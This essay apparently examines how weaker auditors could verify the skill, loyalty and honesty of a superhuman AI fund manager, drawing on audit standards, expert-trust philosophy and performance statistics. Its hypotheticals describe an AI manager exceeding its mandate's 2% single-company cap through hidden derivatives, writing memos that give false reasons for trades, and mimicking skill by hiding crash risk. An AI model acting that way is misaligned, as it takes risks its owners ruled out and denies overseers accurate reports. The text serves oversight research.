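# Verifying the judgment of an AI investment manager more capable than its auditors

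## The problem of auditing a judgment that cannot be repeated

Public investment funds, such as state pension reserves and sovereign wealth funds, have independent auditors because the people whose money it is cannot check the managers themselves. These auditors rarely invest as well as the managers do, but they usually do not have to, because they can follow the managers' reasoning, redo the calculations and compare the trades with the rules. If an AI manager invested better than any human, its auditor could read every trade and memo and still be unable to work out whether a given purchase was wise.

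AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. A weaker checker can often find out whether a computer program runs correctly. Investments are harder to check because a sound one can lose money, and auditors may never learn whether it was sound.

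### What AI systems do with money in 2026

Nobody has shown that any AI system invests at a superhuman level, but AI agents, meaning systems that take actions through software without a person approving each step, already trade. Customers of the American brokerages Robinhood and Webull can connect agents such as Claude or Codex to their accounts and let them buy and sell, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Hindustan Times republished in September 2026. Moomoo, another trading platform, opened to agents in April, and its US chief executive estimates that they could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. *Scalable Capital to Allow AI Agents to Manage Investment Portfolios* (Faridi, 2026) reports a similar step by a Munich company with more than a million customers.

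Professional asset managers also use AI tools. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, gives the example of Man Group. The firm's quantitative equity unit confirmed in mid-2025 that it was using a system called AlphaGPT to generate trading ideas, write the code for them and test them on past data. BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analysis and rebalancing workflows across more than $21 trillion of assets. Neither is an example of a fund that has handed over its judgment to AI.

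The evidence on performance is thin. One trader in the *Journal* article says that his account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 over a few months with an agent's help, and that a single options trade returned more than 500%. Luck could also explain one huge win in a small account over a short period. The same article cites a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, in which researchers asked AI models for general investment strategies. The models favoured concentrated portfolios, highly valued stocks and companies with heavy media coverage, and they did not appear to beat passive benchmarks. Simulated tests of AI investors add a little evidence, but superhuman investing remains an assumption. It is worth making because auditors could check a manager no better than themselves in the ordinary way, so the hard case is a more capable one.

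### A fund of 1,000 billion

Suppose a public fund holds 1,000 billion in some currency. Its mandate is a written statement of the manager's goals, the limits it must respect and what it may not buy. Its benchmark is a reference portfolio, such as a fixed mix of world shares and bonds, that the fund could hold cheaply without anyone exercising judgment. The active return is the fund's return minus the benchmark's. If the fund earns 9% in a year when the benchmark earns 7%, the active return is 2 percentage points.

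The AI manager claims an average active return of 2% a year, or 20 billion, with a standard deviation of 4%. The standard deviation measures how widely the yearly returns scatter around their average, so a year that came in 40 billion above or below that average would be unremarkable. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the information ratio, here 2 / 4 = 0.5, which measures how much a manager adds for each unit of risk it takes in departing from the benchmark.

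If the claim is true and yearly active returns are normally distributed, the fund will still trail its benchmark in about 31 years out of 100. Before costs, a manager with no skill and equally volatile active returns would trail it in 50.

### Skill, loyalty and honesty

An auditor may have to judge this manager's skill, loyalty and honesty separately. The manager is skilled if its decisions add value beyond the benchmark for reasons other than luck. It is loyal if it pursues the mandate's objective and stays within the mandate's limits. It is honest if its reports, forecasts and stated reasons match what it did, what it expects and what led to its decisions. These definitions cover only behaviour, so the auditor can use them without settling whether an AI system has motives.

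A manager can be skilled but disloyal. Suppose the mandate caps the fund's exposure to any single company at 2% of assets. The AI manager rates one company very highly, buys shares up to the cap, and adds another 6% through derivatives. These are contracts whose value follows the share price, but they do not appear in the list of shareholdings. The company does well, and the fund profits from a 60 billion risk that its owners had ruled out.

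In the reverse case, which is probably more common among human managers, a manager respects every limit, searches diligently for better investments, and describes its results candidly, but its choices are no better than chance. The public pays the trading costs and gets the benchmark's return or slightly less.

Honesty can also fail on its own. An AI manager might buy shares in a shipping company because of a pattern it found across thousands of price series. An investment committee might balk at that reason, so the manager writes in its memo that the shares look cheap relative to earnings. The purchase is good and the mandate allows it, but the auditor who reads the memo learns nothing about how the manager decides. If the pattern breaks, the auditor will be watching the company's earnings instead. A manager that loses money, breaches a limit and promptly reports both has failed on loyalty,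 and perhaps on skill, but has remained honest.

Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may not help answer another. Twenty years of excellent returns would support a claim of skill but would not show whether the memos were true.

### Sound bets that lose

Results also mislead about single decisions. Suppose the AI manager takes a bet with a 60% chance of winning 1 billion and a 40% chance of losing 1 billion. The bet earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 billion on average, and the possible loss is trivial for a fund of this size. The manager should take the bet, even though it will lose 40% of the time.

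A bet that wins 1 billion with a probability of 95% and loses 30 billion with a probability of 5% has an average result of 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 billion. It is a bad bet, even though it usually makes money. An auditor who graded both decisions by their outcomes would usually praise the reckless one, and would fault it far less often than the sound one.

Decision quality depends on the information the manager had, or should have had, when it chose. The arithmetic in the example is easy only because the probabilities are given. For a real investment, someone has to estimate them before the decision can be graded, and an auditor who estimates probabilities less well than the manager still has the original problem of checking a judgment better than their own.

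### Why the auditor cannot simply redo the work

Auditors typically resolve doubt by reperformance, which means independently repeating a procedure or calculation to see whether it gives the same result. This works well when the auditor is at least as reliable as the person who did the work. Suppose a payroll clerk gets 99% of entries right, a careful auditor gets 99.9% right, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the auditor is right about 91% of the time, so a mismatch can be treated as a finding.

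If the AI manager takes the clerk's place and predicts which of two shares will do better over the next year, it might be right 60% of the time and the auditor 52%, again with unrelated errors. They would disagree on almost half of all questions, and the manager would be right in 58% of those disagreements. A mismatch is now weak evidence that the auditor is wrong. Agreement does not help much either, because the answers they share would be correct 62% of the time, against 60% for the manager alone.

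A larger gap in ability makes this worse. The disagreements also fall on the decisions that earn the 20 billion a year, since a less able investor would not have made them. If the auditor blocked every trade it could not justify independently, the fund would hold roughly the portfolio the auditor would have chosen, and there would be no reason to employ the AI manager.

The auditor could rerun the software on the stored inputs. If the system gives repeatable outputs, a match would be good evidence that the log is genuine and that the approved version made the decision. It would not show that the judgment was good, because a flawed system would reproduce its own mistake.

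### How auditors already handle estimates they cannot observe

Auditors face a milder form of this problem in ordinary company accounts. Some figures cannot be observed, such as the cost of a pending lawsuit, the share of borrowers who will default, or the value of an asset that rarely trades. Management has to estimate them, often with complex models and with more knowledge of the business than the auditor has. International Standard on Auditing 540 (ISA 540) sets out the international rules for checking these estimates. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) approved the current version in June 2018. IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) reports that, before the revision, audit inspectors had repeatedly criticised the quality of work on estimates.

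*International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 540 (Revised)* (2018), the edition from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), requires the auditor to decide whether an estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, which is a less demanding test than whether it is correct. The auditor must use at least one of the three approaches the standard sets out.

An auditor can check an estimate against later events. If a lawsuit settles in February, the settlement is evidence about the December estimate, though the auditor has to consider what changed in between. Outcome-based review applies this to an AI manager, judging it by what happened after its decisions. Under the standard, as with the two bets above, a gap between estimate and outcome does not by itself make the estimate wrong. It counts against management mainly when management had the relevant information at the time or could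 reasonably have obtained it. For market values, according to the guidance, an explanation of why a price moved may be poor evidence because the market's view can change fast. The auditor may learn more from how specific assumptions, such as cash flow projections, turned out. That suggests asking the AI manager to forecast things other than prices.

Another approach is to test how management made the estimate. The auditor checks whether the method suits its purpose, the arithmetic is right, the assumptions are consistent, the data are reliable, and management took proper steps to understand the uncertainty. Two methods for auditing an AI manager come from this approach. In process-based review, the auditor judges the manager by how its operators build, limit, change and monitor it, and by its recorded reasons. In decision sampling, the auditor examines some decisions closely to draw a conclusion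 about all of them.

Under this approach, the auditor must test controls whenever direct checks on the figures cannot supply enough evidence, which would always be the case with a superhuman manager. A weaker auditor could readily test controls over access to a model, changes to it and its approved versions. But according to the guidance, management generally finds it harder to design effective controls over subjectivity and uncertainty than over complexity. An auditor could confirm that nobody had tampered with the AI manager and still not know whether its view of Brazilian growth was sensible.

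The remaining approach is for the auditor to develop an independent estimate, or a range limited to amounts the auditor has evidence for and considers reasonable. A weak auditor would have to choose between a wide range that passes nearly everything and a narrow one that may exclude the right answer. The natural substitute is to compare the manager's answers with those of a challenger model, a separately built system given the same task, but the auditor would then have to vouch for the challenger.

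Another duty in ISA 540 remains workable when the manager is more capable than the auditor. The auditor must consider whether management's judgments together indicate bias, even if each is reasonable on its own. If fifty property valuations all sit near the top of their plausible ranges, the pattern is suspicious even though any one of them could be reasonable. Spotting it takes counting more than valuation skill. The opinion piece at CFA Institute describes a similar problem in investment, where a portfolio slowly builds up a concentrated risk although no individual trade breaches a limit. An auditor without the skill to choose those trades could still add up the exposures they create.

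The auditor can also decline to give a clean opinion. When the auditor cannot obtain sufficient evidence, ISA 540 directs them to consider what that means for the audit or the published opinion. It is unclear how well any of this works in practice, even with human managements. The IAASB survey of 2026 asks respondents whether auditors struggle to challenge judgments that rest on complex or subjective inputs, and whether changing economic conditions make past estimates hard to review. These questions indicate where the board expects trouble but do not establish how common it is.

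### Hiring an expert to check the expert

An auditor who lacks specialist knowledge can bring in an expert, such as an actuary or a property valuer. A companion standard, ISA 620, as amended in January (IAASB, 2026), requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity. The amendments were narrow, and IAASB (2026) says they were meant to keep the standard consistent with new ethics rules on external experts. The Financial Reporting Council's British edition, *ISA (UK) 620* (2019), also requires the auditor to gain an understanding of the expert's field and evaluate whether the expert's work is adequate.

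These duties assume that a suitable expert exists, as one does for a difficult insurance liability. If an AI manager invests better than every human, only another AI system could have comparable ability, and the auditor would have to establish that system's competence and objectivity with the same limited means. Objectivity could be harder to establish, because a second system from the same developer, or one trained on much the same material, might share the manager's blind spots without anyone intending it.

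### What a novice can know about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined a general form of this problem in *Experts* (2001), which asks whether a novice who stays a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, considers trying to settle the disputed issue oneself, but calls that route "extremely unpromising" because experts have the advantage of their training. An auditor who tries to reperform the AI manager's judgment faces the same obstacle. The alternative is to assess the experts, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The list also applies to the auditor's case, although the AI manager's only rival may be the passive benchmark.

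Arguments lose most of their value as evidence when the auditor is less capable than the manager. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. He says a novice can still infer indirectly which expert is better when one answers every objection and the other cannot, but warns that quick, smooth delivery is an unreliable sign of expertise. In AI systems it is almost no evidence, because current language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Testing an argument against an equally capable opponent might still help, which is the idea behind experiments in which AI systems debate before a weaker judge.

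Agreement helps only under a condition that Goldman states precisely. Write H for the claim in question, X for the event that one expert believes it, and Y for the event that a second expert does. On learning that both believe H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If two experts say H is true, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, each opinion multiplies the odds of H by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and together they raise the odds sixteenfold. If the second expert is just as likely to go along with the first when H is false as when it is true, the second factor is 1 and the odds rise only fourfold. Adding more experts who follow the first in this way does not raise the odds further.

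Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, disputes this, arguing that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The auditor can be wary without settling that dispute, because a second model that errs wherever the first does can never expose the first one's errors. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader, raises a related concern about AI investors in the Hindustan Times article, warning that agents searching the same public data could crowd into similar positions.

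Credentials are also a poor basis for trusting the AI manager. Goldman treats a degree or licence as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered the field, but no human examiner could certify mastery beyond human level. He also allows a novice to extend trust from proven experts to the people they have trained. Letting a new version of the manager inherit its predecessor's reputation in the same way would be safe only if the update had preserved whatever made the old version good.

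Auditors can still use evidence of interests and biases, though an AI manager's differ from a person's. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader can use that finding without knowing any oncology. An AI manager may draw no salary, but its developer has revenue at stake, and its training rewarded some behaviour over others. If training rewarded reports that pleased a committee, the auditor has a reason to distrust the reports. Auditors don't need to be good investors to investigate who built the system, who profits from it and what its training rewarded. The answers are much better evidence of the system's loyalty and honesty than of its skill.

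Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. He gives the example of a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could tell whether the prediction was true, but on the day anyone there can check it by looking up. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person has expertise without acquiring any. Goldman concedes that a juror can hardly collect the track records of rival witnesses. A fund's auditor is much better placed because every trade is on file.

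A track record is weaker evidence of skill in investing than in predicting eclipses. Goldman's confidence in track records rests partly on how hard the right answers are to guess. A doctor, for example, picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and engineers find one of very few sequences of steps that will land a spacecraft on the moon. Whether a fund beat its benchmark last year has only two possible answers. If the AI manager's claim in the example is true, it beats its benchmark in about 69 years out of 100, while a manager that guesses does so in 50.

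## What investment returns can show about skill

Counting the years in which a fund beats its benchmark ignores the size of each win and loss. Auditors can get more out of the same record with a t-statistic. This divides the average active return by its standard error, which is the amount by which luck typically throws the average off. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so

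t = average active return / (standard deviation / √years) = information ratio × √years.

*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) gives the same relation for the Sharpe ratio, which investors usually calculate from returns above a risk-free interest rate. The paper's method also applies to information ratios.

If the AI manager's results match its claim of 2% a year with a standard deviation of 4%, the standard error after four years is 4 / √4 = 2 points, and t is 1. After 16 years, the standard error is 1 point and t is 2. Researchers commonly treat a t of 2 as significant because a manager without skill would get a t at least that far from zero, in either direction, only about one time in 20.

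### How long the auditor has to wait

Sixteen years is optimistic, because a manager with a true ratio of 0.5 will have a t-statistic below 2 in half of all 16-year periods through bad luck. An auditor who wants a good chance of recognising real skill has to wait longer.

Suppose the auditor tests only for results above the benchmark and accepts a 5% risk of passing a manager with no skill. The manager then passes if t exceeds 1.645. Because of luck, the observed t varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so a skilled manager has an 80% chance of passing if its expected t is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487. The expected t is 0.5 × √years, which reaches 2.487 after 24.7 years. By then a skilled manager would have added about 500 billion to the fund, and the auditor would still have had a one-in-five chance of failing to confirm its skill.

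| True information ratio | Years until t is expected to reach 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 155 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 25 | 47% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 6 | 94% |

These figures assume that skill stays constant and that each year's result is independent of the last. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of years needed. Price Action Lab, a trading website, repeats an example from the economist Kenneth French, in which a manager beats the market by 5 percentage points a year with a volatility of 20%. The ratio is 0.25, and t reaches 2 after 64 years.

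Failing the test on a short record is therefore only weak evidence that a manager lacks skill. After five years, a manager with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would pass only about 30% of the time, so an auditor would usually report "no evidence of skill" simply because the record was too short. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring this problem as one of five common errors in judging investment performance.

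Using daily returns in place of yearly ones hardly helps. It gives the auditor about 250 times as many observations, but the ratio of average to scatter is much smaller for a day than for a year, and the two effects cancel. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, shows this with a formula that he developed with the mathematician David Bailey, the minimum track record length. It gives the number of periods after which an observed ratio SR exceeds a chosen hurdle SR* with a given confidence:

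minimum length = 1 + [1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²] × [z / (SR − SR*)]²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Skewness is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses, and kurtosis measures how heavy the extremes are, with a value of 3 for a normal distribution. If the observed yearly ratio is 0.5, it takes 10.8 years of normally distributed daily returns, or 11.0 years of monthly ones, to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero. Both figures are lower than 25 years because the formula takes the observed 0.5 as given, while a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 will show a lower one half the time.

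How long a track record an auditor needs depends on both the observed Sharpe ratio and the threshold it is tested against. If the observed ratio is 1.0, it takes 2.7 years of daily data to show that the true ratio is above zero, but 10.9 years to show that it is above 0.5. Confirming that the AI manager has some skill is therefore much easier than confirming that it is better than a good human investor.

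Large losses also lengthen the track record needed to show skill. If monthly returns have moderately negative skewness (−0.72) and heavy extremes (a kurtosis of 5.78), a manager with an observed Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs a 12.3-year record. López de Prado describes a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns were normally distributed, the confidence that its true ratio is above zero would be 98%. Adjusting for its sharp losses lowers that confidence to 91%, below the usual 95% standard.

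### Why a few large bets reveal little

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed a relation that explains where an information ratio comes from. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

The information coefficient measures skill per forecast. It is the correlation between how the manager predicted investments would perform relative to the benchmark and how they did perform. Breadth is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a year. If every bet wins or loses the same amount, a coefficient of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time. With 100 independent bets a year, the information ratio is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, which is the ratio the AI manager claims.

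Substituting Grinold's relation into the t-statistic gives t = information coefficient × √(total number of independent bets on record). With a coefficient of 0.05, t is expected to reach 2 after 1,600 bets. A manager that makes 100 independent bets a year would need 16 years to make that many, and one that makes four a year, for example by choosing between shares and bonds each quarter, would need 400 years.

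A fund can make many small decisions and still have this problem. Suppose the AI manager makes 100 equally good bets a year, but one of them, perhaps a large reduction in American shares, accounts for 90% of the variance in its active return. Its information ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, and t is expected to reach 2 after about 95 years. The other 99 decisions are still recorded, but auditors can learn almost nothing about them from the fund's total return.

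Auditors should also be wary of counting each holding as a separate bet. Menchero writes that many practitioners do this, although it is correct only if the investments' returns relative to the benchmark are uncorrelated. Fifty purchases that all depend on falling interest rates are close to one bet. He also describes a model by Ding and Martin in which the manager's forecasting skill, measured by the information coefficient, varies from one period to the next. In this model, adding investments cannot raise the information ratio above the average coefficient divided by its standard deviation. If the coefficient averages 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.10, the ratio cannot exceed 0.5, even with thousands of holdings.

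The mandate's limits on what the manager may hold protect the fund, but they can also make a skilled manager take longer to recognise. A later version of Grinold's relation multiplies the information ratio by a transfer coefficient, which measures how much of the manager's judgment survives those limits. If 60% survives, a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and the time until t is expected to reach 2 rises from 16 years to 44.

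### Choosing the best of many records

The calculations so far apply to a manager that the fund picked before seeing its results. Developers of an AI manager are more likely to build many versions, test them all on past data (backtesting) and offer the one that did best. Even if none of the versions has any skill, the best performer will have a good record.

Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, give the size of this effect. If K worthless strategies have independent scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the highest is about

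(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹[1 − 1/K] + γ × Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(K × e)],

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. For 100 strategies the result is 2.53.

Over 16 years, the information ratios of managers without skill vary by luck around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 / √16 = 0.25. The best of 100 would be expected to have a ratio of 2.53 × 0.25 = 0.63, which is higher than the AI manager's 0.5. Fewer than 30 versions would be enough for the best to have an expected ratio of 0.5.

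*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a test that adjusts for the number of strategies tried. It compares the observed Sharpe ratio with the highest ratio expected by chance if none of the strategies had skill, allowing for the length of the record, skewness and kurtosis. The usual standard for passing is a value of 0.95. Suppose an AI manager has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over 16 years of normally distributed monthly returns. The value would be 0.98 if its developer had tried one version, but 0.30 if the developer had tried 100 independent versions.

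Harvey and Liu reach a similar conclusion with a different method. In their example, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years would be very strong evidence if only one strategy had been tested. If the strategy was the best of 200 independent attempts, the evidence is about as strong as a ratio of 0.32 from a single test. They argue against the common practice of halving every backtested ratio, because marginal results need a large discount while the highest ones need only a small one.

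This seems to happen in practice. Bailey and López de Prado cite a 2015 study of exchange-traded funds launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014. The underlying strategies beat the market by an average of about 5% a year in backtests before launch, and by about zero after launch.

An auditor can make the correction only with a record of everything the developer tried. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of daily data should test no more than 45 variations of a strategy, and an automated search can test far more than that in an afternoon. Related versions count for less than independent ones, so the auditor also has to estimate how many of the trials were effectively independent. Without a complete record, no ratio is high enough to show skill. Returns earned after the fund has chosen its manager don't need this correction, unless the fund runs several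 managers and reports only the best one.

The probability that a passing manager is skilled also depends on how common skill was among the candidates. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists mistaking a test result for this probability as another common error. A tutorial, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), makes it when it calculates a value of 0.90 for an invented strategy and concludes that there is a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. If 50 out of 1,000 managers have a true ratio of 0.5 and the others have no skill, 40 of the skilled managers and about 48 of the others pass the 25-year test, so fewer than half of those that pass are skilled.

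### Disasters missing from the record

A t-statistic reflects only returns that have already occurred. A manager might beat its benchmark by 2 points in most years but fall 48 points behind it in one year out of 25 on average, a pattern that selling insurance against market crashes can produce. Its average active return is 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 48 = 0, so the manager adds nothing. Yet it has a 52% chance of going 16 years without a disaster, and its record would then look superb.

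Adjusting for skewness doesn't help, because the auditor would have to estimate it from 16 good years, which include no disastrous losses. With 95% confidence, 16 years without a disaster rule out only disasters with a yearly probability above 17%.

A manager could produce such a record deliberately or innocently. An AI system that learned from a few calm decades may have found that certain risks always paid off, and may take them in good faith. The auditor can learn more about this danger from the fund's current positions than from its returns, by calculating what those positions would lose if share prices halved or a major borrower defaulted. But the auditor has to list the plausible disasters first, and a more capable manager may have exposed the fund to one that the auditor did not think of.

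### A manager that keeps changing

The 25 years of returns needed to test a ratio of 0.5 must also come from the same manager, and developers replace AI models far more often than that. If the fund adopts a new version every year, each version leaves only a one-year record. A version with a ratio of 0.5 would then have an expected t of 0.5 and would pass the 5% test about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a version without skill.

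The auditor could pool the versions and treat them as one manager. This would show whether the developer has tended to supply good versions, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't protect the fund against a new version that is worse than its predecessors.

Leaving the AI manager unchanged would keep its record relevant, but it would mean running an obsolete system for decades. The market would still change during that time. Other investors copy what works, so a pattern that made money in one decade may have disappeared by the next. A long record is therefore strong evidence that the manager was skilled on average over the period, but weaker evidence that it still is.

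### A fund large enough to move its benchmark

Active return makes sense as a measure if the benchmark's return would have been the same without the fund. A fund of 1,000 billion may be big enough to change the benchmark's return, especially if it invests mainly in one country.

Part of the distortion is arithmetic. If the benchmark is the whole market and the fund owns a quarter of it, the fund's return counts for a quarter of the benchmark's. If the fund beats all other investors by 2 points, it beats the market by only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. The auditor would understate the manager's skill, but could correct for this because the fund's share of the market is known.

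Price changes that the fund itself causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the fund has 2% of its assets, or 20 billion, in a company that makes up 0.5% of the benchmark, and its further purchases push the share price up by 10%. The existing stake's gain adds 0.20% to the fund's value, while the benchmark rises by 0.05%. The active return rises by 0.15 percentage points, or 1.5 billion, although the company has not improved. Part of this gain may vanish when the fund tries to sell, but a growing fund might not sell for many years.

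A large fund's purchases can raise the price it pays for later ones, so its size can also make a good manager look worse. To separate skill from this price pressure, the auditor would have to know what prices would have been if the fund had not traded, which nobody can observe. Models can estimate those prices, but the auditor would then rely on another judgment that is difficult to check.

### AI investors tested on past markets

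Simulations can avoid the long wait, because a computer can run through 30 years of history in hours. In one simulation, Ed deHaan and Suzie Noh of Stanford, with Chanseok Lee and Miao Liu, built an "AI analyst" and let it adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 American share funds between 1990 and 2020 (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*).

The researchers first trained the system on market data from 1980 to 1990 to learn how 170 variables related to later share returns. The variables all came from public sources and included simple ones, such as interest rates and credit ratings, as well as measures of the tone of company reports. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the researchers retrained it every year on all the data up to that point.

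Each quarter, the system sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares from a better group. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund. It kept each fund's risk and number of holdings about the same. At the end of each quarter, the researchers recorded the result and reset the portfolio to the human manager's actual holdings.

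The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and the analyst did better than 93% of the managers. DeHaan says the team spent a year looking for a mistake and did not find one.

Luck is unlikely to explain a result across so many funds and years, though funds that hold the same shares are far from independent bets. Hindsight is a more serious concern. The annual retraining kept future returns out of the model, but the researchers chose its variables and methods, including random forests, which did not exist in 1990, decades later, when the profession knew much more about what had worked. The simulation also assumed that only one investor had the tool. Noh says that if everyone used it, "much of the advantage would go away". A fund of 1,000 billion would lose some of the advantage even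 as the only user, because it could not change half of its holdings every quarter, as the AI analyst did, without moving prices.

JPMorgan tested a different kind of system in July 2026. NDTV Profit reports that the bank's strategists built eight agents on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents classified the economy into one of four states by growth and inflation, then moved money between shares and bonds. In backtests over two decades, the best agent beat a fixed portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year, with lower volatility. All eight beat that portfolio after adjustment for risk, and they also beat the bank's own rules-based model.

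Twenty years is a short period for judging an advantage of this size. If the agent's active return had the same 4% standard deviation as the AI manager's, its information ratio would be 0.175 and its t-statistic about 0.8. For the t-statistic to reach 2, the standard deviation would have to be below about 1.6%. The 0.7-point advantage was also the best result among eight agents, and choosing between shares and bonds offers few independent bets. All eight did well, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because they faced the same two decades and relied on models that had probably read much the same material. JPMorgan's strategists warn against "uncritically accepting" the agents' answers and remain wary of handing over allocation decisions.

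### Models that have read about the test

The JPMorgan agents also had an advantage that no investor had at the time, because their language models had learned from text describing the 2008 financial crisis, the 2020 pandemic and what markets did afterwards. Letting future information into a backtest is called look-ahead bias. With older systems, researchers could prevent it by supplying only data from before each decision. That does not work for a language model, because the future information is already in its parameters.

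*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how a model's forecasts can draw on knowledge of the outcome. Models are trained on articles written after an event as well as before it, so a model that has learned of a company's loan announcement may also have learned that the shares soared. In one case from July 2020, a company's shares rose by as much as 318% on the trading day after such an announcement. The press covered the episode so heavily that the training data for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, almost certainly included it. Asked to predict the effect of the announcement, the model could give the right answer from memory. To detect this, the paper tests whether a model can recall if a named company's shares closed up or down on a given date. If a model's forecasts are most accurate when it is most likely to remember the outcome, an auditor has reason to discount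 them.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), which offers a standard test for the problem, reports that backtested returns often collapse when trading moves past the end of the model's knowledge. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) notes that long backtests mislead and that the period after the model's training data ends is too short for reliable conclusions. For example, a model with one year of unseen data can show a t-statistic of 2 only if its information ratio for that year is 2, four times what the AI manager claims.

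Researchers are trying to get more use out of the long backtests. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes eliciting what the model remembers about a company and date, then subtracting the influence of that memory from the prediction the model makes when it reads documents from the time. The strength of the correction varies with the company and date. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes another approach, which is to hide the dates and the names of the investments. A model that still performs well is less likely to be relying on memory.

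Both methods leave the auditor with some doubt. A capable model might recognise 2008 from price patterns alone, and hiding a company's name also removes information that an honest investor would use. If performance drops, the auditor cannot easily tell how much of the drop occurred because the model could no longer rely on remembered outcomes and how much because it had less information on which to base its judgment.

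### Live tests

Only trading in real time ensures that a model has not already seen the prices it is tested on. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives language models current prices and news and asks them to divide a portfolio among US stocks or among contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections. Some models adapted their decisions to the news. However, models with high scores on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, did not reliably trade better. An auditor therefore should not infer investment skill from a model's general reputation.

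*When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four designs of trading agent, using different language models, in live tests on shares and cryptocurrencies. The designs differed in features such as attitude to risk and use of memory, and the agents' behaviour ranged from aggressive to cautious. The choice of language model had less influence on the results than the agent's design.

No language-model agent has existed for close to 16 years, so live tests cannot yet confirm a ratio of 0.5 by the usual standard. *When Agents Trade* suggests that a continuous record of one manager is also harder to build. If the surrounding software affects results more than the model does, a new memory system or revised risk instructions may turn the AI manager into a different investor, even when its developer reports that the model is unchanged.

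## How a manager without skill can pass a test of results

A good record can hide the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet, and a manager without skill can exploit this to pass the tests in the last section. A mimic is a manager or forecaster who looks skilled but is not.

### Selling insurance against a crash

The classic method is to sell put options. A put option on a share index pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, the strike price. Econbrowser, an economics blog, gives an example with the index at about 1250. The option costs $750 and pays $100 for every point the index is below 1150 on an agreed date. The seller usually keeps the $750 and pays nothing, but owes $20,000 if the index is at 950 on that date.

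In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) used real market prices to calculate the record of an imaginary fund he called Capital Decimation Partners, which made its money by selling such options. Each month from 1992 to 1999, the fund sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strike prices about 7% below the index's current level.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
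|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.94 over eight years gives a t-statistic of about 5.5, yet the strategy involves no forecasts or research. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and ended the year up 87.3%. An auditor might easily have taken that recovery as further evidence of skill.

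Waiting for enough crashes to measure their probability is impractical. Lo calculates that if a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 years of data.

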